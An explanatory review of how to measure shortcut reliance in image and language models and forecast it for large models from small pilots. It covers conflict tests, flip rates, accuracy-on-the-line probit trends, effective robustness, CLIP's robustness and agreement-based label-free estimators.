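# Predicting shortcut reliance in large models from trends across small ones

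## Shortcuts, shifted tests and model families

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, an animal classifier may use grass as evidence of a cow because most photographs of cows show them on pasture. Shortcut reliance is how much a model's outputs depend on the shortcut when the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Large models cost much more to train than small ones, so developers would like to measure shortcut reliance in small models and forecast it for a large one.

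### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that recognition algorithms labeled cows correctly on Alpine pasture but missed or misclassified them on a beach. Newer models still use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on images of objects pasted onto increasingly unsuitable backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds. When the researchers removed the object, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

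The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside a random part of the collected data, train on the rest, and score the model on the part set aside. Such test data are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, such as a new hospital, a later year or another set of cameras.

An ID test contains the same coincidences as the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather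 than shape. The ID test could not have shown this, since shape and position both predicted the correct label on every image.

Most real coincidences between a shortcut and the label have exceptions, and in the Waterbirds dataset they can be counted. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of two imaginary classifiers, one uses only the bird and gets one image in twenty wrong, whatever the background, and the other uses only the background.

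| Imaginary classifier | Test with the training proportions | Test with each bird split evenly between backgrounds | Only birds on the "wrong" background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uses only the background | 95% | 50% | 0% |

Both models get the same score on the ordinary test. The images that would distinguish them make up only a twentieth of that test, too few to noticeably change the average.

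### Tests that measure reliance

The last column of the table is a conflict test, which uses examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Similar tests exist for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In many training pairs that share words, the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) test language models on pairs such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer", which share words even though the second sentence does not follow from the first.

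A related measure is worst-group accuracy. The tester groups examples by correct answer and cue, which gives four groups for Waterbirds, and reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. To use this measure, someone has to identify the cue and label it in every test image. A model may also do badly on a group because it saw few training examples of it, whether or not it relies on the cue. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images showed a waterbird on land.

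A third approach changes the input. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a tester removes the cue and leaves everything else alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured it for a cue in the prompt: a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen option X, where X was always wrong. The formula is

flip rate = P(answer is X | cue present) − P(answer is X | cue absent).

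Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three language models. This increase measures the cue's effect better than the raw rate does, because the models chose X about 22% of the time without the cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes a similar comparison without editing any text. It checks whether the model gives the cue's label more often on training examples where the cue contradicts the correct label than on examples without the cue.

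Removing information can also test whether a model relied on it for a single answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, withheld one piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, and asked the model the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four tries without it. The test ignores whether the answer is correct, so it can also detect reliance on good hints, which conflict tests alone would miss.

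Editing an image can leave traces that hurt accuracy by themselves, so image tests need a further control. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Both versions have editing traces, but only the random one removes the background's information about the object's class. The difference in accuracy between them, which the researchers call the background gap, was about 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

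### Why OOD accuracy is only indirect evidence

Many studies report none of these measures and instead treat low accuracy on an OOD test as a sign of shortcuts. But accuracy can also fall because the new images are blurred, the animals stand at odd angles, or the classes are harder to tell apart.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of real wildlife photographs sorted by background, to test CLIP models, which match images with written descriptions. One CLIP model recognized 97.62% of ice bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Wang and colleagues interpreted such gaps as a measure of reliance on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid one region of each image at a time to find which regions had led to individual errors. The CLIP model they examined misclassified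 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones. They traced only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones to the background. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. Background errors therefore explain between one and two points of a gap of more than 14. That estimate is probably too low, because an unusual background could also make the model confuse two similar cats, and this method would count that error as caused by the animal. Even so, the accuracy gap is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the background.

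Deliberately damaging a cue raises a similar problem. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed texture, shape and color in turn and measured the remaining accuracy. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroyed local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling patches may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They suppressed texture with blur and shape with a gentler warping, and compared the two at strengths that reduced the differences between categories by similar amounts. All five of the older-style networks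 they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture.

Both groups also note that a conflict test shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, not how much the model depends on either cue in ordinary recognition. Shortcut reliance matters when cues disagree, so conflict tests are better suited to studying it than to describing in general which cues a network uses. However, a model can follow a cue in a conflict test because the artificial images make that cue unusually prominent, as Burgert and colleagues argue about texture.

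### Model families and the scaling law

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a design and, ideally, the same training data. Size usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Pilot models are the small or briefly trained members of a family that researchers use to fit a trend.

The best-known trends of this kind concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts; for a language model, it reflects how little probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or behavior to its size, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularized the usual form:

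L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the pilot models. If α were 0.5, making a model four times as large would halve the second term. With plenty of data, the logarithm of the loss above E falls in a straight line against the logarithm of size, which makes it tempting to extend the line to larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their trends to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They used the fits to choose the balance of size and data for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with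 the same amount of compute.

They also note that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, which is the practical reason to forecast shortcut reliance. A developer who finds that the pilot models rely on a bad cue can change the data before paying for the full run, and such changes can work. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy on objects with systematically mismatched backgrounds rose by 22.3 points, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat.

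Pilots can be very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one graphics processor, and tested the fits on a model of 268 million. But a badly tuned set of pilots can hide a real trend, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step the model takes at each update. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

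### The probit transform

Unlike loss, accuracy has an upper limit of 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to accuracies must eventually reach that limit. Researchers who compare ID with OOD accuracy address this by stretching the scale with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Gains near 100% are stretched more, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to about 64%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that trends between the two accuracies were much closer to straight on this scale.

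### From size to shortcut reliance

A forecast of shortcut reliance often runs through several inferences that writers treat as one.

The step from size to ID accuracy assumes that the large model will share the pilots' design and data, that the pilots were well tuned, and that the fitted curve continues. It also assumes that lower loss brings higher accuracy on the task. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data are the same. They also cite a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

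**From ID accuracy to OOD accuracy.** This prediction assumes that the large model will fall on the same line as the pilots. Many shifts produce such a line, a finding known as accuracy on the line, but some do not. When Miller and colleagues tested tumor detectors on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

**From OOD accuracy to shortcut reliance.** This step assumes that the shortcut causes the errors, and that its share of them stays about the same as models grow. A larger model might raise its OOD accuracy by getting better at recognizing animals in odd poses and distinguishing similar species, while depending on the background as much as before. The CounterAnimal errors suggest that this could happen, and making the two earlier steps more precise would not reveal it.

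Researchers can also predict shortcut reliance directly from model size by running a conflict test or a removal test on every pilot and fitting a trend to the results. They then don't need to predict accuracy first, but someone must already have identified the cue and built a test for it. The pilots must also be able to do the task. On a conflict test with two possible answers, a score of 50% could come from a model that follows the shortcut half the time or from one that is guessing. A removal test can help to separate them, because a pure guesser's answers do not depend on the cue. Finally, the trend must hold beyond the largest pilot, but some behaviors appear suddenly with scale or worsen before they recover.

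## Accuracy on the line across thousands of trained models

Researchers discovered how closely OOD accuracy can follow ID accuracy while checking whether reusing test sets had inflated image classifiers' scores. By 2018 they had been choosing classifiers by their scores on the same few test sets for almost a decade. Many suspected that the best scores were partly luck, because anyone who tries enough models will find one that happens to suit those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested this by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck. Most models lost 4 to 10 percentage points on the new images, but newer, more accurate models lost less than older ones.

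### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then did the same for ImageNet. They drew photographs from the sources that the original creators had used, copied the original labeling instructions, and ended up with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and two formulas described the results well:

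CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test images, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

The more likely explanation was that the new images were slightly harder for the models. To measure how much this could matter, Recht and colleagues asked online workers which candidate photographs showed a given class. They then built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers selected the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when workers selected the images 73% of the time, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. All three sets had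 correct labels and came from the same website, and on each one the models' accuracies formed a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original test set.

Recht and colleagues also sketched how such lines could arise. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that set is

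accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on every test set, so plotting probit accuracy on one test set against another gives a straight line. The line's slope depends on how much difficulty varies within each set, and its height depends on both that variation and the difference in average difficulty. The researchers offered this as an illustration rather than the true explanation. It assumes that a single number describes each model. Describing a classifier that can use a shortcut takes at least two numbers, one for how well it recognizes the object and one for how much it follows the cue. Models that differ in both may not fall on one line.

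The probit scale also fitted the results better than the raw formulas did. According to the raw CIFAR-10 formula, a model with 43% accuracy on the original test would score zero on the new one, although guessing at random among ten classes gives 10%.

### More than 3,000 models

Miller and colleagues checked whether these lines also appear when the test data differ in other ways. They trained many models on data from one source, varying the design, the training settings and the amount of data. They scored each model on an ID test and an OOD test, and plotted it as one point on probit axes. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbors to modern neural networks. Including partly trained versions, they produced about 100,000 test results.

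They used R² to measure how well a line fit. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Training data | OOD test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the set built by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same ten classes in ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
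| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-drawn objects | The same objects on other background textures | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

FMoW is the most practical of the successes, because a developer would plausibly train a model on past images to identify the use of a building or piece of land, then apply it to later ones. However, nobody designed these test sets to make a particular shortcut fail, so the high values are weak evidence about what happens when one does.

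An R² near 1 also does not guarantee an accurate prediction for every model. When a plot includes both very weak and very strong models, the line can account for nearly all of the variation and still miss individual models by a point or two. Miller and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter conjecture for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt set of Recht and colleagues. It says that for every model trained in the standard way on the ID data alone,

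|Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept) − OOD accuracy| ≤ 1 percentage point.

Standard training here means minimizing the average error on the training set. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because it is possible to build a model that falls off the line. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy on the original test set and 84% on CIFAR-10.2 is changed to guess at random on half of the images. Its accuracies fall to about 52% and 47%, but the line for CIFAR-10.2 (given below) predicts only about 41% OOD accuracy for a model that scores 52% on the original test set. The line is therefore an observed regularity in how models learn, not a mathematical requirement for every classifier.

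### Model size, training time and data quantity

The most useful result for extrapolation is that making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line without changing the line. Miller and colleagues varied the depth of ResNets, a common type of image network, from 18 to 101 layers, and the number of features in a simpler type of model from 1 to 16,384. They also tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In each case the models stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line, with an R² of 0.99.

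On satellite images, average accuracy also followed the line, with an R² above 0.99 in every variation. Accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world followed it with an R² above 0.91.

A small network, a half-trained network and a network trained on a tenth of the data can all serve as pilot models for fitting the same line. The developer can then predict the large model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, without a separate formula for how size affects robustness. But Miller and colleagues drew the smaller training sets at random from the full set, so they did not show that pilots can use a different kind of data. Their largest networks were also small by current standards.

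### Forecasting a strong model from weak ones

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, reported the slope and intercept for the neural networks in the collection that Miller and colleagues had trained. For CIFAR-10.2 the line is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.768 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.287.

For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit is 0.842. Multiplying by 0.768 and subtracting 0.287 gives 0.359, which the normal CDF converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of about 64%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the probit is 1.645, the line gives 0.976, and the predicted OOD accuracy is about 84%.

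The stronger model loses less accuracy between the two tests, 11 points instead of 16, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. The shift more than triples the stronger model's error rate, from 5% to about 16%, and less than doubles the weaker model's, from 20% to 36%. Whether better models on this line are "more robust" therefore depends on whether the user cares more about the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors.

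Suppose a developer has only two pilots, with ID accuracies of 60% and 70% and CIFAR-10.2 accuracies of 46.3% and 54.6%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, a line through these two points predicts 84% on probit axes but 75% on ordinary axes. The probit forecast is the correct one if the trend continues.

Small errors in the pilots' scores can grow a lot over that distance. The CIFAR-10.2 test set has 2,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the first pilot's OOD score were one point too low and the second's one point too high, the forecast would rise from 84% to 89%. More pilots, spread over a wider range of accuracies, would make the forecast more stable.

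A forecast beyond the best pilot also assumes that the line does not bend, but on ImageNet-A it bends sharply. This test set contains only photographs from the web that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) found that models weaker than this network on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Someone who had only the weaker models would have forecast failure at every size. The same could happen with any test built from the failures of one model.

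Miller and colleagues saw smaller irregularities at both ends of the accuracy range. On ImageNet-A and two other shifted versions of ImageNet, the line fitted to standard networks did not predict the weakest models well. At the high end, two of their most accurate CIFAR-10 models fell below the line on CIFAR-10.2 but above it on CIFAR-10.1. Those two were also trained on extra unlabeled images, so either the extra data or a bend in the line at high accuracy could explain the results.

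Most of the lines were fitted to weak and strong models together, so a high R² shows that one line can describe both groups, but not that the weak models could have predicted the strong ones. Testing that would require fitting the line to the weak models alone and then checking it against the strong ones.

### Where the line broke

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a tumor-detection task. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital, so ID accuracy alone could not predict which of these models would work there.

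Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the weak correlation on Camelyon17. Random differences between training runs were not enough to explain it, since averaging each model over ten runs left R² almost unchanged, at 0.39. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet did not help either. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and randomly changing the colors of the training images to imitate these differences helped most. It raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. All of these models had fairly high ID accuracy, however, so the result may not hold for weaker ones. The improvement suggests that the original models depended on color to different degrees. If so, Camelyon17 is more like a shortcut problem than the shifts that gave clean lines are.

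Gaussian noise was more puzzling because it is so simple. Adding independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of 0.44. When the researchers matched the noise's correlations between pixels to those of the images, R² rose to 0.93, an increase their theoretical model of the line predicted. The same kinds of image damage produced straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the type of shift alone does not determine whether a line will appear.

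In iWildCam, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the OOD test uses cameras at new locations. The researchers scored these models with a measure that weights rare and common species equally. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the camera photographs. R² was 0.881 for the pretrained networks and 0.536 for the others. Miller and colleagues suggested that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may have taught the pretrained networks to cope with unfamiliar viewpoints. Changing weight decay, a training setting that discourages large parameters, also shifted the line for the pretrained networks. Pilots that differ in this setting could therefore lie on different lines.

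An earlier version of iWildCam shows that a poor ID test can also hide a trend. The dataset's cameras take pictures in bursts, and that version put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test. The ID test therefore contained photographs almost identical to training images, which could not show which networks had learned more. The pretrained networks all had high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so their points formed a nearly vertical line.

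### Effective robustness

Once researchers have a line, they can measure how far a particular model departs from it. Taori and colleagues explained the need for this with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted test, but its standard accuracy should have given it a much larger advantage. They defined effective robustness as

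ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

where f is the model and β is the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a standard model with the same ID accuracy. On the CIFAR-10.2 line, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of about 6 points. If β comes from pilot models, ρ is also the error of the forecast, and it is positive when the large model does better than predicted.

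Positive effective robustness does not always mean a better model. The classifier that guessed on half of its images would be about 6 points above the line but worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. They found that training models to resist deliberately misleading changes to images gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test, but for one common type of network it lowered accuracy on the shifted video frames by an average of 8.5 points.

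"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" covers 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that developers had specifically tried to make robust. Most of the developers' methods brought little or no benefit on seven kinds of natural shift, such as rebuilt test sets and objects in unusual positions. The main exceptions were models trained on much larger and more varied data, and even they gained little on the rebuilt ImageNet test. On that test, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the line.

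Training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the full set, changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

### Why CLIP left the line

The first large departures from the line came in 2021 from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it classifies images without training on ImageNet labels, by choosing the class description that best matches each image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. When the researchers trained CLIP fully on ImageNet labels, almost all of its effective robustness disappeared.

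Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) noted in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the CLIP models lost only 6. The cause was unclear because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways. They considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, using written descriptions at test time, and CLIP's training objective, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption.

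To isolate the effect of captions, one study recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It compared models trained on the images with this text to models trained on the same images with class labels. The caption-trained models stayed roughly on the line of standard ImageNet models, so learning from language had not made them more robust. However, the best of them reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models as accurate as CLIP.

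A second experiment kept the varied web images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million photographs without their captions, then gave it class labels by searching the captions for class names. It performed about as well as a model trained by CLIP's method. They ruled out the number of images as the cause because training on random subsets of a dataset had not changed effective robustness in earlier work. They concluded that the variety of the training images accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use varied images that nobody had labeled.

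Later work mostly supports the emphasis on data, but shows that "more varied" is too simple a description of the data that helps. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the source of the pretraining images can raise effective robustness, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites evidence that adding more images does not necessarily do so. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), CLIP models trained on LAION, a public web collection, coped better with unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's own collection, but worse with unusual backgrounds and poses. The choice of data can therefore reduce a model's dependence on one cue but not another. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models outside natural shifts.

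Web data might also help because the web contains pictures much like the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined this by removing training images that resembled the test sets. This hurt CLIP's performance more than removing random or dissimilar images, so close matches do contribute. But they do not explain all of CLIP's robustness, because *Feature contamination* (2024) cites controlled experiments in which CLIP kept much of it after researchers removed such images.

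A more basic objection is that the standard ImageNet test is ID for models trained on ImageNet but OOD for CLIP, which learned from other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) accounted for these differences and found no effective robustness gain for zero-shot CLIP. On this view, CLIP seemed to deviate from the line largely because researchers had measured its ID accuracy on the wrong test. CLIP does lose less accuracy on the shifted tests, but this may not show that it generalizes unusually well beyond its own training data.

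Under both interpretations, pilots should share the large model's pretraining data, because pilots trained only on ImageNet are a poor guide to a model pretrained on the web. But pretraining does not always change the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, the networks reached higher accuracy but stayed on the original lines. CLIP with a newly trained final layer also stayed close to the satellite line, perhaps because the web has few satellite photographs.

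### Language models

The best recent evidence on what moves the line comes from language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They used loss in place of accuracy, and related a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers to test questions:

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

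Here E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on that data can reach on the text, E₂ is the lowest they can reach on the questions, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The formula fit well across many models and tests. Changing the model's size, the amount of text it could read at once or the usual training settings had almost no effect on the curve. Even replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which processes text differently, had little effect. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially.

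Two pairs of models with about 420 million parameters show how much training data can matter. A Llama and a Mamba model trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, had the same average loss on general text, 3.41, and nearly the same loss on the test questions, 4.68 and 4.70. The corresponding models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had higher losses on general text, 3.58 and 3.63, but much lower losses on the questions, 4.04 and 3.88. A forecast for a large FineWeb-Edu model based on the Pile models would have been far off, even if the trend had fit the Pile models perfectly.

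This extends the main finding of Miller and colleagues to language models, with some differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched ID and OOD tests, so they compared loss on general text with loss on quizzes about common sense, science and other subjects. Loss can also improve while accuracy does not. One Mamba model never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on them followed the curve. Some models from another group departed from the curves, possibly because they used the same parameters to represent input words and to predict output words.

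*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) calls ID performance a trivial source of correlation between scores on different OOD datasets. The study tests language models on several OOD datasets at different points in training, subtracts the part of each score that ID performance predicts, and checks whether the remainders are correlated. If two models have the same ID accuracy, a difference in their shortcut reliance could show up only in these remainders. Averaging over a whole test set can still hide that difference, because the set may contain subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

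## Agreement between models as a substitute for labels

Developers need correct answers for the OOD data to fit an accuracy line, but they often don't have them. A hospital considering a tumor detector has plenty of tissue slides, but a pathologist would have to examine each one before the hospital could score the detector on them. Baek and colleagues found that developers can often estimate the line from unlabeled data by counting how often pairs of models give the same answer.

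For two models h and h′, agreement is

Agr(h, h′) = share of examples x on which h(x) = h′(x).

Agreement is calculated without the correct answers, so it does not reveal accuracy on its own. Two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly agree on 68% of them if their errors are independent, and on 100% if they make the same errors.

### The agreement line

Baek and colleagues studied hundreds of networks on more than 20 OOD tests. They plotted pairs of networks as points, with ID agreement on one axis and OOD agreement on the other, both on the probit scale. They reported three regularities, which they call agreement on the line:

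- When accuracy follows a tight line (R² of at least 0.95), agreement does too.
- When both lines are tight, they have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy follows a line only loosely (R² of at most 0.75), so does agreement.

| OOD test | R²: accuracy, agreement | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 |
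| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999, 0.996 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997, 0.993 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995, 0.996 | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.998, 0.995 | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 |
| iWildCam | 0.738, 0.424 | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263, 0.226 | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 |

A developer can therefore check without labels whether accuracy is likely to follow a line. On Camelyon17, the loose fit for agreement would have given a developer reason not to trust ID accuracy as a guide to accuracy at the new hospital. The slopes for accuracy and agreement happen to be close there, but neither line fits its points well.

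Predicting an actual accuracy also requires the agreement line to match the accuracy line, which nobody can confirm without labels. Baek and colleagues tested the match by drawing 1,000 random sets of ten models and computing the difference between the two slopes in each set. For five of the six tight shifts they examined, the range that held 95% of the differences included zero. For the sixth, CIFAR-10.2, the range ran from −0.120 to −0.030, so the agreement line was reliably steeper than the accuracy line.

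### From agreement to a forecast

The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labeled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the ID data and on unlabeled OOD data.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

For a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy (a probit of 1.645), the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%, so the label-free estimate is about 0.7 percentage points too high.

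On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line gives an accuracy of 87.6% for the same model, and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The label-free estimate therefore implies an error rate of 12.4% instead of 16.4%, which misses about a quarter of the model's errors. A developer without labels would have had no reason to trust this estimate less than the one for the other test, because agreement followed an almost perfectly straight line on both.

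ALine-S uses the OOD agreements only to find the line. The other estimator, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the OOD data. If the accuracy and agreement lines share the same a and b, then for any pair of models

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) + a × {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′))}.

Acc is accuracy, and the developer can measure everything on the right-hand side. The part in curly brackets is the gap, on ID data, between the pair's average accuracy and its agreement. ALine-D assumes that the gap on OOD data is a times this gap.

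Suppose two models have ID accuracies of 90% and 95%, agree on 91% of the ID examples and 80% of the OOD examples, and a is 0.85. The right-hand side is 0.842 + 0.85 × (1.463 − 1.341) = 0.946, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 83%. This is an average for the pair, so estimating each model's accuracy requires at least three models. With three, the probit accuracy of model A is the average for A and B, plus the average for A and C, minus the average for B and C. With more than three, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that fit them best.

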